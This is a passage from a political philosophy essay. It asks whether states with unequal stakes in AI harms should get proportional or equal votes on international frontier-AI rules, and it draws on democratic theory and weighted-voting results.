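# Proportional or equal voice for states unevenly affected by AI harms

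## Who should have a say when AI harms fall unevenly

Countries face different dangers from artificial intelligence and would gain or lose unequally from rules meant to reduce those dangers. Proportional voice is the view that a country's influence over the rules should grow in proportion to what it stands to gain or lose, while equal voice is the view that every country should have the same influence regardless of its stake. Democratic theorists argued over this choice for citizens and towns long before anyone raised it about states and AI.

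Suppose governments are about to vote on a rule for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Under the rule, no company may release a frontier model, and no army may use one, until international inspectors have tested it. A small island state has no AI companies and few office jobs, but its people would suffer along with everyone else if AI systems escaped human control. A country with a large call-centre industry would gain time, because each delayed release would postpone the replacement of its workers by cheaper AI. A country at war would have to wait for targeting software that it wants now, and might not trust its enemy to wait too. The country where the developers have their headquarters would give up revenue, taxes and perhaps its lead over rivals. Few people would claim that these four countries have equal stakes in the vote, but it is much less obvious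 that the difference should change how many votes each one gets.

The example involves four harms. Loss of control means that AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot regain control. Job losses occur when employers give tasks to AI, and they fall hardest on places that depend on selling that work. Data extraction means that companies take text, images and records from a population to build their models, while most of the profit goes elsewhere. Military AI does harm through weapons and targeting systems that select or attack people with little human judgement.

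Three kinds of body now make rules for AI. National governments, and the European Union on behalf of its members, pass the binding laws. Groups of mostly rich states, such as the G7 and the OECD, agree on principles and codes of conduct, and countries outside the group have no vote on them. The United Nations gives nearly every state one vote in its General Assembly, but the Assembly's resolutions on AI are recommendations, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance that it set up in 2025 is a forum for governments to talk. The island state can therefore vote on the Assembly's recommendations but not on the binding laws that other governments pass.

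### Voice, stake and exposure

Voice means formal influence on a collective decision, such as a vote, a seat or a veto. A stake is how much better or worse off a party would be under one option than under another. If u(rule) stands for how well a country fares when the rule passes, and u(no rule) for how well it fares when the rule fails, then

stake = | u(rule) − u(no rule) |

The absolute-value bars remove the plus or minus sign, so a stake has a size but no direction, and two countries with equal stakes can want opposite things. *Democracy and Proportionality*, by the philosopher Brighouse and the economist Fleurbaey, measures stakes by human flourishing and not by money alone. This matters here because a developer's lost revenue and a call-centre worker's lost livelihood do not compare well in dollars. The article adds that feeling strongly about an issue does not by itself create a stake.

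People easily confuse exposure with a stake. Exposure is how far a harm could reach a party, while a stake is how much a particular rule would change what that party can expect to lose or gain. Suppose that without the testing rule, the island state and the call-centre country would each expect to lose 100 units because of AI. The rule would cut the island's expected loss to 40, but the other country's only to 95. They are equally exposed, but their stakes in the rule are 60 and 5. If the rule would leave the developers' home country 60 units worse off on balance, that country has the same stake as the island but will vote the other way. Claims to a larger say usually start from exposure ("we are the ones who will suffer"), but proportional voice depends on stakes, which have to be estimated by forecasting what a particular rule would do.

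### Being affected and being bound

The all-affected principle holds that people whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. It is usually traced to Roman family law. In 531 the emperor Justinian ruled on minors who had several guardians. Where the guardians managed the estate together, one guardian's consent was normally enough. But an act that would end the guardianship needed the consent of them all, because it would be absurd to abolish a person's office without that person's agreement and perhaps without their knowledge. Justinian reasoned that all of them should approve what touched them all. *The All Affected Interests Principle in Democratic Theory and Practice* (Warren, 2017) describes how the maxim moved from private law into democratic theory over recent decades.

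The maxim has changed a good deal since Justinian. Under his law, guardians each held a veto, which is much stronger than a vote. The Latin quoted in *The All-Affected Principle* (Fung and Gray, 2024) also includes the word *similiter*, "similarly", which fits the guardians, who held the same office and stood to lose the same thing. The maxim therefore gives no guidance for people whom a decision affects to very different degrees.

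The political scientist Robert Dahl gave the principle its modern wording in 1970, writing that everyone affected by a government's decisions should have the right to take part in that government. Dahl thought this was about the best general principle of inclusion anyone was likely to find, but quickly raised problems with it. Decisions on schools and zoning affect a city's residents differently, so should the electorate change from one decision to the next? If people who pay more tax are more affected, should they have more voice? Dahl also recalled a friend in Latin America saying, half seriously, that people there should vote in United States elections because of what those elections did to their country. The question about taxpayers is the one that comes up again when states argue over AI.

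Fung and Gray are more willing than Dahl to accept such results. In their introduction to a volume of essays on the principle, they suggest that some of its supposed absurdities may be merits in a world where trade, pollution and climate change cross borders. They open with a novel in which a billionaire in Texas fires sulphur into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet. Some regions benefit while others get worse storms, and foreigners, who have no vote, send spies and soldiers. The billionaire closely resembles a frontier AI developer that answers to one government while its models reach people everywhere. In the same volume, Anna Stilz argues against extending votes to outsiders. She says a self-governing group shares values and priorities, and giving votes to people who don't share them could destroy the group's self-determination. A country that hosts AI developers could make the same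 argument about its own laws.

The main rival is the all-subjected principle, the view that those bound by a decision should have a say in it. Lagerspetz (2015), in *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*, illustrates it with Olympe de Gouges, who argued during the French Revolution that because women could be executed under the law, they should also be able to enter the legislature. Under this principle, who has a claim to a say in the testing rule depends on the rule's legal form. If the rule is a treaty, the states it would bind have a claim. If it is a domestic law of the developers' home country, only the people under that law do, and the island state has no claim even though the models still reach it.

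Warren thinks the all-subjected principle draws a clear boundary but loses relevance, because so much of what now shapes people's lives comes from decisions that never bind them. Goodin and Arrhenius (2024), in *Enfranchising all subjected*, reconstruct the principle sympathetically but end by suggesting that it might best serve as a subset of the all-affected principle. Lagerspetz keeps the two principles separate, since being bound is a legal status and being affected is a causal fact, and many laws of a person's own country have no practical effect on that person. This distinction seems correct, and it makes the all-affected principle the natural starting point for AI, because most of the harm would arrive by causal routes rather than through laws.

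### Who belongs, and how much each one counts

William Chan, who leads a Cambridge course on AI and democratic values (Cambridge Advance Online, *Dr William Chan*), considers who should have a say in AI companies' decisions in a 2026 article, *The boundary problem of democratising AI in the workplace*. The boundary problem is an old puzzle about who belongs to the demos, the people who govern themselves together as equals. A vote cannot settle it, because someone would first have to decide who may vote. Advocates of "democratising" AI want members of the public to help design models or sit on companies' oversight boards. Chan weighs four grounds for admitting outsiders on equal terms: the company's choices affect their interests, they share an identity with the other members, the company has authority over them, or their presence would have good effects, such as better decisions. He concludes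 that outsiders plausibly meet only the first, which justifies a modest input, and that employees should remain the main decision-makers.

Chan's argument is fairly persuasive for a company's design meetings, but it helps less with states. When Chan discusses control of technology firms by a democratic state, the people entitled to a say are that state's citizens, which leaves out the people of the island and of the call-centre country. Chan also understands membership as equal rights, so the only options are an equal part or "some say", which Chan finds too weak a demand to be controversial. Proportional voice differs from equal voice in allowing the graded shares between those two.

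Applied to a rule for frontier AI, the all-affected principle includes nearly everyone. Lagerspetz illustrates one reason with a choice between two options, one affecting only A and the other only B. If only people actually affected could vote, nobody would know who could vote until the vote was over. The political theorist Robert Goodin therefore argued in 2007 for including everyone whom a decision could possibly affect, and accepted that in principle virtually everybody should then vote on virtually everything. Lagerspetz objects that a principle that includes everybody can no longer draw boundaries. This objection matters little for frontier AI, because a loss of control could affect almost every state, and even a stricter reading of the principle would include almost all of them.

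When everyone included has an equal vote, the people a decision concerns most can still be outvoted. Lagerspetz imagines 1,000 people whom a decision affects and a million whom it does not, all with a vote. Goodin saw no problem in such cases because people with no interest in the matter would vote at random, their votes would cancel out, and the thousand would decide. Lagerspetz answers that real people vote on trivial interests, mistakes and old prejudices. Random votes would not cancel exactly either. With a million of them, the gap between the two sides has a standard deviation of 1,000 votes, as many as the whole affected group can cast. Even if the thousand were unanimous, chance alone would defeat them about one time in six. If they split 600 to 400, it would overturn their majority about two times in five.

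The all-affected principle cannot remedy this because it has no rule for weighting votes. Angell and Huseby (2020) accept the principle, and state in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes* that a right to a say is compatible with many ways of weighting it. Lagerspetz, who rejects the principle in its usual form, reaches the same conclusion through history. In Swedish and Finnish local elections, a voter once had between 1 and 100 votes, depending on taxes paid. Prussia sorted its voters into three classes by tax, and each class chose a third of the electors. Lagerspetz calls these systems instruments of class domination but finds the reasoning behind them consistent, in that people with more property got more influence because they had more to lose from public decisions. Since a defender and a critic of the principle agree that equal votes do not follow from being affected,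 the case for equality probably needs another basis.

Under proportional voice, states with more at stake get more say. Equal voice gives every state the same say, and it can draw on sovereign equality, the legal principle that states are equals, which many bodies express as one state, one vote. A third view, sufficient voice, holds that everyone should have enough of a say, whether or not the shares are equal. Lagerspetz's fallback position comes close to this view. It holds that anyone significantly affected by a decision has a claim to be heard, which may mean a right to information, consultation or appeal, but not a claim to an equal vote.

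The principle of proportional voice began with persons, so applying it to states requires a further choice between two weights, both of which count as proportional. A person-based weight adds up the stakes of a state's people, while a state-based weight uses their average stake, so population doesn't affect it. Suppose the island has 100,000 people with a stake of 50 each, and the call-centre country has 100 million people with a stake of 2 each. The call-centre country gets 40 times the island's weight if stakes are totalled (200 million against 5 million), but the island gets 25 times the call-centre country's weight if they are averaged (50 against 2).

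Votes are also an imperfect measure of influence. Voting weight is the number or share of votes that a party casts, while voting power is how often those votes can change the result. If three states hold 49, 49 and 2 votes and a motion needs 51 to pass, any two of them can pass it but none can alone, so the state with 2 votes has as much voting power as either of the others.

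## The argument for weighting voice by stakes

Brighouse and Fleurbaey start from the principle that power in any decision should be proportional to each person's stake in it, whereas most theories of democracy start from equal power. Under their principle, equal votes are correct only where stakes are roughly equal, as they think is the case for citizens in a national election. Someone with no stake gets no vote, so the same principle determines both who gets a vote and how much each vote counts.

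Brighouse and Fleurbaey believe that people already follow this principle without naming it. Towns run their own affairs without a national vote, and shareholders vote according to the shares they own. Individual rights fit the same pattern, because a person has nearly the whole stake in what she believes or where she lives. A strict egalitarian would have to put every important decision to a worldwide vote. But the principle also takes decisions away from local groups when the effects spread. They think it calls for some sort of world government, since so many decisions now have effects across borders. They only mention this and do not work out what would become of states. On their view, a frontier AI developer's home country cannot treat the release of a model as its own affair if the effects reach everyone.

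### Respect and autonomy

Brighouse and Fleurbaey base the principle on equal respect, autonomy and better outcomes. Their argument from respect responds to the philosopher Thomas Christiano, who reasons that collective decisions should give everyone's interests equal consideration, and that everyone should therefore have equal power over those decisions. Brighouse and Fleurbaey reply that this works only while stakes are equal. When stakes differ, equal votes give small stakes as much weight as large ones, and people with a great deal to lose have to accept the will of people whom the matter barely affects. They add that respect can be equal and still be slight. A national government that decided every town's local business would treat all towns alike without showing any of them much respect.

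A similar argument appeals to autonomy. If everyone had equal power over everything, people would have equal autonomy but not much of it, because the whole group would rule each member. Shifting power towards those with more at stake gives people more control over their own lives. Angell and Huseby base their view on this argument and illustrate it with three people who vote on three proposals. Each proposal matters immensely to one of them and only slightly to the other two, who oppose it. The stakes in brackets are invented numbers added to their example.

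| Proposal | A | B | C | One vote each | Votes in proportion to stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | Yes (10) | No (2) | No (2) | Fails, 1 to 2 | Passes, 10 to 4 |
| Y | No (2) | Yes (10) | No (2) | Fails, 1 to 2 | Passes, 10 to 4 |
| Z | No (2) | No (2) | Yes (10) | Fails, 1 to 2 | Passes, 10 to 4 |

With equal votes, each person wins the two contests worth 2 to them and loses the one worth 10, while weighted votes let them win the one worth 10 and lose the other two. Angell and Huseby admit that real cases are rarely this tidy. A, B and C could also pass all three proposals with equal votes by agreeing that A will support Y, B will support Z and C will support X. Diplomats make deals like this too. But a state with one serious concern and nothing to offer in return cannot get support this way, and the island state may well be such a state.

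Angell and Huseby conclude that the weight of a person's vote on a decision should depend only on how much that decision affects her interests, relative to everyone else's. Her votes on other decisions should make no difference, so they reject Goodin and Ana Tanasoca's proposal to give each person an equal budget of votes to spread across decisions. They defend their criterion partly by arguing that it would be absurd to give people less say the more a decision affects them, and that it sounds wrong to give someone the same say whether a decision would ruin her life or hardly change it. This is a good reason for letting stakes count, but it does not establish exact proportionality, because many other rules also give more say to people with more at stake. Brighouse and Fleurbaey regard exact proportionality as a guideline and insist only that power should rise with stakes.

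### The weighted-majority theorem

Only the appeal to outcomes comes with a proof. Take two options, x and y, and a voter i. The number of votes that i gets is

wᵢ = | f(Iᵢ(x)) − f(Iᵢ(y)) |

Iᵢ(x) and Iᵢ(y) are how well i's interests fare if x wins and if y wins. The function f converts these levels into social value. It is concave, meaning that it rises by less and less as people become better off, so a gain for someone badly off counts for more than an equal gain for someone comfortable. The bars remove the sign, as in the definition of a stake. The aim is to maximize the sum of f(Iᵢ) over all voters, which philosophers call prioritarian because it gives priority to the worse off. According to the theorem, if everyone votes for the option that is better for them, the option with the larger sum always gets more weighted votes.

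The next table applies the formula to the testing rule for frontier AI. The numbers are again invented, f is the square root, and each country counts as one person.

| Country | Interests without the rule | Interests with the rule | f without | f with | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Island state | 16 | 36 | 4 | 6 | 2 for |
| Call-centre country | 25 | 36 | 5 | 6 | 1 for |
| Developers' home country | 100 | 64 | 10 | 8 | 2 against |
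| Total | 141 | 136 | 19 | 20 | 3 for, 2 against |

The rule passes by one vote, and the sum of f is larger with the rule by the same amount. Without f, votes would be proportional to the raw differences, and the rule would fail by 36 to 31, because the home country loses 36 units and the other two gain only 31 between them. The square root shrinks the home country's loss because that country starts from a high level.

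Berndt Rasmussen's thesis on this voting rule, *Democracy and the Common Good* (2013), sets out the four-step proof in plain words.

1. Suppose x has the larger sum. Then the differences f(Iᵢ(x)) − f(Iᵢ(y)), added up over all voters, come to more than zero.
2. Voters who do better under x contribute positive differences, and voters who do better under y contribute negative ones. Those who do equally well either way contribute nothing and have no votes.
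3. For the total to exceed zero, the positive differences must be larger in sum than the negative ones.
4. The sizes of these differences are the voting weights, and everyone votes for the option that is better for them. So x gets more weighted votes than y.

The proof is short because the result follows almost directly from how the weights are defined. Berndt Rasmussen shows that the same reasoning works for different aims. Someone who wants as many people as possible above a decent minimum can give one vote to each person whom the decision would move above or below it, and none to anyone else. The majority will then choose the option that leaves more people above the minimum. The theorem is therefore no reason to prefer one aim to another, and anyone who uses it must first defend an aim and a way of comparing one person's gains with another's.

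Weighted votes avoid a well-known defect of simple majorities. One majority may prefer A to B, a second B to C, and a third C to A, so that every option loses to some other. Under the theorem, each option has a single sum, so comparing the sums cannot produce such a cycle.

This works only if the weights are specific to each pair of options. Suppose governments can choose between the testing rule, a weaker rule that only requires developers to report accidents, and no rule. The island state may have a large stake in the choice between testing and no rule but almost none in the choice between reporting and no rule, if reports would do little to prevent a catastrophe. Weighting its vote by its average stake would give it too few votes in the first choice and too many in the second. Three options make three pairs, but ten make 45, and treaty negotiations can easily produce ten versions of a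 clause. Brighouse and Fleurbaey concede that measuring stakes pair by pair may be tedious. Berndt Rasmussen adds a limit that matters at least as much in diplomacy. Weighted voting finds the better of the options on the agenda, so no choice of weights can select a still better one that an influential group has kept off it.

### Intensity without direction

Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that a vote is still worth holding even if someone can measure stakes this precisely, because stakes measure the intensity of people's interests and not their direction. An official may know that a plan for data centres matters enormously to a region with cheap electricity without knowing whether its people would rather have the jobs or the electricity. Berndt Rasmussen points out that to pick the best option directly, the official would have to know both how much each person stands to gain or lose and which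 option is better for each. Setting the weights requires only the amounts, because the voters themselves indicate which option is better for them.

This answer is right in principle, but it helps less with AI than with data centres. The island state's stake came from a forecast of its losses with and without the rule, and that forecast already shows which option is better for the island. Officials would lack this information only if they estimated stakes from rough indicators, such as the share of jobs in call centres. Even with a forecast, a vote would still have a purpose, because people may understand their interests better than forecasters do. Brighouse and Fleurbaey also hold that people have an interest in running their own lives and in having others recognise them as able to do so, which a forecast cannot satisfy.

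The proof also assumes that people vote in their own interest, but Berndt Rasmussen shows that the result still holds if some or all of them vote for the common good. Each voter who switches to the common good either votes as before or moves her votes to the better option, so the better option never loses support. The result can fail when voters serve only part of the group, as in Berndt Rasmussen's example of a voter who holds the deciding votes and uses them for her family.

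Governments are much more likely than individuals to vote in this way, since a minister may cast a country's votes to benefit the ruling party or one large company. Votes weighted by the whole population's stakes would then serve only a few people. Brighouse and Fleurbaey discuss a related problem with people who cannot vote for themselves, such as young children. They would give such a person's share of power to the trustee most likely to take correct account of that person's interests. By that standard, a government that ignores most of its people has a poor claim to the votes their stakes would earn, but proportional voice among states gives it those votes anyway.

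### How rough the estimates can be

Nobody will measure stakes exactly, so it matters how much goes wrong when the measurements are poor. *Voters with Stakes Can Ward Off Bad Candidates* (Flanigan, Procaccia and Wang, 2024) studies this using a proposal in Cambridge, Massachusetts, to allow taller buildings to create more affordable housing. In its illustrative numbers, renters who might lose their homes make up 10% of residents and would each gain 100 units if the proposal passed. The other 90% own homes, worry about property values and would each gain 1 unit if it failed. With equal votes, the proposal loses 90 to 10. Yet for every 100 residents, passing it is worth 1,000 units and rejecting it only 90, so the majority picks the option with less than a tenth of the value.

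Researchers on voting measure the size of such a mistake by its distortion, which is the total welfare from the best option divided by the total welfare from the winning option, in the worst case. Here the ratio is about 11, but the worst case has no limit, because the renters could have 1,000 or 1,000,000 units at stake and still cast the same ballots. Every voting rule that uses only people's rankings and involves no chance has this unbounded distortion.

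If each voter's weight matches how much they would gain from their favourite option, and the option with the most weighted first choices wins, distortion is never greater than the number of options. With four options, for example, the winner must have at least a quarter of the weighted votes. Those voters get their favourite, so the winner brings at least a quarter of the total welfare there would be if everyone could have their own favourite. No option can bring more than that total, so the best option is at most four times as good as the winner. The same limit holds if the weight is the gap between a voter's best and worst options. With only two options, weighting by that gap always picks the one with more total welfare, in line with Brighouse and Fleurbaey's theorem.

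The ceiling on distortion depends on counting only first choices, which voting theorists often criticise for ignoring the rest of each person's ranking. Flanigan and colleagues find that under most other common rules, distortion stays unbounded even with perfect knowledge of stakes, because the winner may be nobody's first choice. This is a worst-case result, and they acknowledge that such winners may be rare in practice.

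They also find that even poor estimates of stakes can be useful. If the estimates are wrong by a factor of at most δ, distortion rises by a factor of at most δ. In the housing example, the renters win as long as officials put a renter's stake at more than 9 times a homeowner's. The true figure is 100, so officials could underestimate it by a factor of 11 and the city would still make the better choice.

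Errors on this scale are easy to make with frontier AI. If one forecaster puts the chance of a loss of control at 10% and another puts it at 0.1%, their estimates of the island's stake may differ by a factor of 100. The home country's expected loss of revenue barely changes between the two forecasts, so the choice of forecast determines the island's weight relative to the home country's. The disagreement would be harmless only if it changed every state's stake by the same factor, which would leave their relative weights the same.

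Flanigan and colleagues suggest letting voters reveal their stakes when nobody can estimate them or when the public would not accept unequal weights. Each voter spreads voting weight over several decisions, and the squares of the weights can add up to at most 1. Under some simplifying assumptions about how voters think, the best strategy is to set the weights in proportion to one's stakes. A state with stakes of 60 in an AI rule and 80 in a fishing treaty would give them weights of 0.6 and 0.8, but so would a state with stakes of 6 and 8. The method therefore shows which issues matter most to each state, but it can compare stakes between states only if their total stakes are similar. For this reason, Flanigan and colleagues recommend choosing a set of issues that includes something important to every voter.

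### Justice, expertise and wealth

Brighouse and Fleurbaey think that measuring stakes requires a theory of justice, because what counts as flourishing and how much priority the worse off should get depend on the account of justice one accepts. Their own account is liberal and egalitarian. They argue that if people defined stakes without one, proportional votes would sometimes work against justice.

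Brighouse and Fleurbaey refuse to give extra votes for expertise. The nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill proposed several votes for educated people, who he thought would judge public questions better and more impartially. Brighouse and Fleurbaey object that technical knowledge helps people see whether a policy will work, but gives them no right to represent other people's interests and no particular wish to advance them. Experts may still influence a decision by giving good reasons, because that influence depends on voters accepting those reasons. The AI developers' home country therefore could not claim more votes because its engineers understand the models best, although it could send them to explain the models. *Proportionality in its place* (2025) goes further and proposes weighing stakes in the debate itself, with citizens giving each claim weight according to how much the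 decision affects the person making the claim.

Angell and Huseby reject the priority for the worse off. On their reading, Brighouse and Fleurbaey measure a person's stake by how far she is from the position that justice would give her. Angell and Huseby imagine A, whose whole life plan depends on a decision, and B, who is barely affected by it but is slightly worse off than justice requires. They say that this measure would give B the larger stake, which is plainly wrong.

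It would be wrong, but it does not follow from the theorem. The formula weights people by how much the decision changes their situation, and the priority for the worse off only adjusts the size of that change. If f is again the square root, and the decision moves A between 100 and 49 and B between 81 and 79, then A's stake is 3 and B's is about 0.1. Brighouse and Fleurbaey's looser remarks about justice may have invited the misreading.

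Two other objections are stronger. Angell and Huseby point out that worse-off people may hold mistaken views about justice and use their extra votes for policies that make them poorer, which would earn them still more votes next time. They also note that people disagree about justice and should settle that disagreement democratically, whereas f has to be chosen before anyone votes. This second objection seems especially serious among states. In the earlier table, the choice between the square root and no adjustment decided whether the testing rule passed, so governments would argue about the function instead of the rule.

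But Angell and Huseby's discussion of the rich shows that they need something like f themselves. If property and investments create interests, votes in proportion to interests might give the rich more power than the poor. They answer that money is only one kind of interest. The owner of a proposed factory has a stake in whether it goes ahead, but so do people who care about the local environment or need housing, and there may be many of them. They also say that autonomy matters more to people who have little of it. A billionaire who might lose a large sum on one of many investments could therefore have a weaker claim than a small group of poor people who might lose a site essential to their way of life. They admit that some rich people would still have more influence than some poor people.

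The answer is reasonable, but its second part gives extra weight to people because they have less autonomy. Angell and Huseby insist that this differs from a theory of distributive justice. Someone would still have to decide how much more a unit of autonomy is worth to a person who has little, and people will disagree about that too.

### Developers and their home states

Proportional voice gives more power to the states that AI would harm only when their stakes are larger, because the formula doesn't account for whether a state is a victim. A state that would lose money if a rule passed has a stake in the same sense as a state that would lose lives if it failed. In the opening example, the island and the developers' home country each had a stake of 60, so they would get equal votes and cancel each other out. In the table above, the home country had the largest raw stake of the three and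 would have outvoted the others without the square root. Any tilt towards poor or vulnerable states comes from the theory of justice that people use to set the weights.

Angell and Huseby suggest another way to favour victims. They assume that any plausible version of the all-affected principle would filter out offensive interests, such as an interest in harming others. This filter would leave most of the home country's stake intact. Developers want revenue, and their governments want taxes and a lead over rivals. They may be reckless about the harm to other countries, but they do not seek it. A filter wide enough to exclude their interests would also exclude many ordinary commercial ones.

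A country's weight depends on how the stakes of its people are combined. *On the Weights of Nations* (Barberà and Jackson, 2006) considers unions in which one representative votes for each country, and looks for the weights that maximise the total expected benefit to the union's people. It finds that a country's weight should equal the net gain its people can expect when the vote goes their representative's way. If 62% of a country's people favour a proposal, 38% oppose it and all feel equally strongly, the country's weight should reflect only the 24% left after the opponents cancel out an equal number of supporters.

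Suppose the home country has 100 million people. Ten million of them depend on the AI industry and would lose 6 units each under the testing rule, while the other 90 million would gain half a unit each from safer models. Their stakes add up to 105 million units if gains and losses are counted alike, and a government that sided with the industry would cast all of that weight against the rule. The country's net loss, however, is only 15 million. A group of small states that stood to gain a total of 50 million would lose the vote if weights followed total stakes and win it if they followed net stakes. Barberà and Jackson's method is clearly better for states, but it makes the direction of people's stakes matter again, since whoever sets the weights must know how evenly a population tends to divide. It would also give governments a reason to exaggerate how united their people are.

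Governments could also change their real stakes. *The Axiom of Consent* (2026), which builds a theory of legitimate authority on stakes, lists several problems with measuring them, including that people may misreport their stakes and that the stakes may depend on the decision itself. With frontier AI, weighting votes by stakes could therefore reward the wrong behaviour. A country that expects a vote on a testing rule could build more data centres and let more of its economy depend on untested models, which would give it more to lose and so more votes to cast against the rule. A country that retrained its call-centre workers would have less to lose and so fewer votes. Fixing the weights early could prevent this, but they would soon be out of date because the field changes so quickly. *The Axiom of Consent* recommends recalculating the result under several plausible scales, and reporting different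 kinds of stake separately when they cannot honestly be put on a common scale. This would at least show when an outcome depends on how someone chose to compare revenue with safety.

Even if stakes were measured perfectly, proportional voting could let one state override all the others. Suppose the home country would gain 500 units from releasing a model without tests, and ten other states would lose 40 units each because of the danger. If votes were proportional to these stakes, the release would pass by 500 to 400 with all ten opposed. Brighouse and Fleurbaey derive individual rights from the proportionality principle, but only for matters in which one person or group has the whole stake, and here all eleven states have a stake. Anyone who thinks the ten states should be able to refuse the risk would have to argue for a veto or a fixed limit on danger on grounds other than proportionality.

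## The argument for equal voice, among persons and among states

If the AI developers' home country could outvote ten endangered states, those states would object to the danger, but they might also object to living under another country's decisions. The main argument for equal voice is based on the second objection. Because that objection is about how the parties relate to one another, the argument does not depend on their stakes being equal.

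### Superiors and inferiors

Philosophers known as relational egalitarians, including Elizabeth Anderson and Niko Kolodny, think that justice requires people to live together as equals, with nobody ranked above anybody else. Ingham (2021), in *Representative Democracy and Social Equality*, explains how they argue from this ideal to equal political power. In the American South under segregation and in South Africa under apartheid, the group at the top of the social order also held more political power. Relational egalitarians infer that unequal power helps create social ranks, or is even part of what makes them ranks. They conclude that people need equal opportunities to influence political decisions in order to be social equals. On this view, someone with two votes ranks above a neighbour with one, even if she has twice as much at stake and votes with his interests in mind.

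The argument seems to rule out elected representatives too, because a member of parliament has far more power than the people who elected her. Kolodny answers that voters delegate their power to her, and that nobody becomes a lawyer's inferior by hiring one. Ingham finds this unconvincing, since many voters chose another candidate and none could choose to have no representative. Ingham imagines an enslaved man whose late owner's will lets him pick his next owner from a short list. Being able to choose does not make him the new owner's equal. Ingham argues instead that social equality requires equal arbitrary power, meaning power to influence decisions on a whim. Representatives can have more power than citizens as long as they don't have more arbitrary power. But voters can cast a ballot for any reason or none, so Ingham counts unequal voting rights as a departure from social equality.

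In *Differential Voting Weights and Relational Egalitarianism* (2020), the philosopher Andreas Bengtson argues against Anderson and Kolodny that people can relate as equals, both morally and socially, while their votes carry different weights, and that relational egalitarians should sometimes find unequal weights more just than equal ones. This seems right when the weights change from one decision to the next. In the earlier example of three people voting on three proposals, A outweighed the others on X, B on Y and C on Z, so it would be hard to say which of them was the superior. Prussia's class voting was different because the richest taxpayers had the heaviest votes at every election.

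The relational argument therefore counts against lasting differences in voting weight much more than against differences as such. But proportional voice would create a lasting difference in decisions about frontier AI, because the developers' home country would have large stakes, and so a heavy vote, in nearly every decision about frontier models.

### Equal budgets and weighted reasons

Robert Goodin and Ana Tanasoca proposed a compromise in 2014, which Angell and Huseby quote and reject. Under the proposal, anyone whose interests a decision affects may vote on it, but each person has one vote in total to divide among the decisions that matter to them. Someone with property in both Australia and the United States could cast 0.7 of a vote in one country and 0.3 in the other. Goodin and Tanasoca keep the totals equal because they think extra votes for people with more material interests would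 go against the egalitarian impulse in democracy.

With three people whose stakes are 10, 2 and 2, an equal budget works as well as proportional votes. A would put 0.71 of a vote on X, while B and C would each put 0.14 against it, so X would pass. The two methods give different results when one person has more at stake overall. Suppose D would lose 10 units on each of three proposals and E would gain 1 unit on each. With equal budgets, both would spread their votes evenly, and every proposal would tie.

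Angell and Huseby repeat Brighouse and Fleurbaey's reply to the argument from equal respect, which rules out an equal budget for D and E. They also find it unclear what Goodin and Tanasoca are equalizing. Goodin and Tanasoca want everyone to have the same power over the world, but a vote in France influences more of the world than a vote in Sweden, and they give no clear way to measure the difference. An equal budget also makes a person's say in one decision depend on what else is happening to her. If a second threat appears, she has to take votes away from the first, although the first is as serious as before.

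Giving states equal budgets of votes could help the island state in a way that Angell and Huseby do not consider. The island state, which has little to offer in vote trades, could put its whole budget on the testing rule, while larger countries would have to save votes for decisions on trade, currencies and wars. But the home country might care enough about AI to put its whole budget on the rule too.

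*Proportionality in its place* and Tanasoca both propose weighing stakes in the debate itself while keeping votes equal. Each citizen makes claims and judges the claims of others. Equal votes avoid the ranks that worry relational egalitarians. But the proposal works only if people judge each other's claims fairly, and nobody can check whether they did. Governments are worse placed than citizens to judge fairly, because diplomats usually vote on instructions and their job is to press their own country's claim.

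### Having enough of a say

In *Having enough of a say*, Bengtson and Nielsen (2025) defend sufficient voice, the view that everyone needs only enough of a say. They argue that among persons, having enough of a say will usually require having an equal say, because votes are a positional good, meaning that the value of a person's votes depends on how many others have. If they are right, sufficient voice will usually not resolve this dispute by allowing some people more say than others without wronging anyone.

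The value of a positional good to its owner depends on how much of it other people have. A master's degree, for example, helps a job-seeker more when everyone else has a bachelor's degree than when everyone else has a doctorate. Votes are also positional, since one vote makes its holder a dictator if nobody else has any, but gives her the least influence if everyone else has two. Bengtson and Nielsen illustrate this with two selfish people who must decide how to divide a cake. If A has more than half of the votes, A decides alone, whether B has 49% or 1%. They add that wealth cannot make up for a lack of influence, because they think people need enough of each.

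To test this argument, suppose that one of a country's five million voters, picked at random, gets a second vote. The others still seem to have enough of a say, so sufficient voice would apparently allow something that equal voice forbids. Bengtson and Nielsen reply by going back to the reasons for wanting equal votes. People may need votes to protect their interests, to govern themselves or to live together as equals. If one extra vote in five million is too small to matter for these purposes, it does not make anyone unequal in a relevant way. If it does matter, it lowers the value of everyone else's vote, and they no longer have enough of a say. Equal voice and sufficient voice therefore both allow the extra vote in the first case and both forbid it in the second.

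Bengtson and Nielsen still prefer "enough" as the basic idea, because equality alone cannot explain why it is better for everyone to have a vote than for nobody to have one. People are equal in both cases. Similarly, if developers released frontier AI models without asking any government, all governments would have an equal say, namely none, and a pure egalitarian would have no objection to how those governments stood in relation to one another. Egalitarians can answer that they want people to have something and to have it equally, but Bengtson and Nielsen think this answer relies partly on sufficiency.

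They also compare two small inequalities. In one, everyone has one vote except a person who has two. In the other, everyone has two votes except a person who has one. By the standard of equality, these seem equally bad, but the second looks worse because one person clearly has too little. An egalitarian could explain this by counting how many people are ahead of the worst-off voter. But by that count, a dictatorship would be no worse than the first case, since only one person is ahead in both.

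The positional argument is convincing for two people and a cake, but it weakens as the number of voters grows. Suppose five states have 3, 2, 2, 1 and 1 votes, and a motion needs 5 votes to pass. For any one state, the other four can divide into yes and no in 16 ways. A state with 1 vote can change the result in 2 of them, compared with 6 if all five states had one vote each. It has lost two thirds of its voting power, whereas B had none. The idea of a positional good doesn't settle whether 2 out of 16 is enough. Bengtson and Nielsen allow for some of this when they write that sufficient influence requires an "at least roughly" equal distribution.

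The value of some other forms of influence depends less than a vote's does on how much influence other states have. If inspectors had to send their test results to every government, the island state would learn just as much from them however many other governments read them. A right to appeal against a release would also keep much of its value if other states had it too. Sufficient voice can therefore offer states something distinct from equal voice, but mainly through rights like these, which Lagerspetz also recommended for people affected by a decision. When states decide by vote, having a sufficient voice tends towards having an equal one.

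### What sovereign equality requires

The United Nations Charter bases the organisation on the sovereign equality of all its members, and most other major international bodies have copied the phrase. Viola, Snidal and Zürn (2015), in *Sovereign (In)equality in the Evolution of the International System*, distinguish three kinds of equality within it. Functional equality means every state runs its own affairs and none may command another. Legal equality means courts and other legal bodies apply the same law to every state in the same way. Political equality means equal representation and equal votes.

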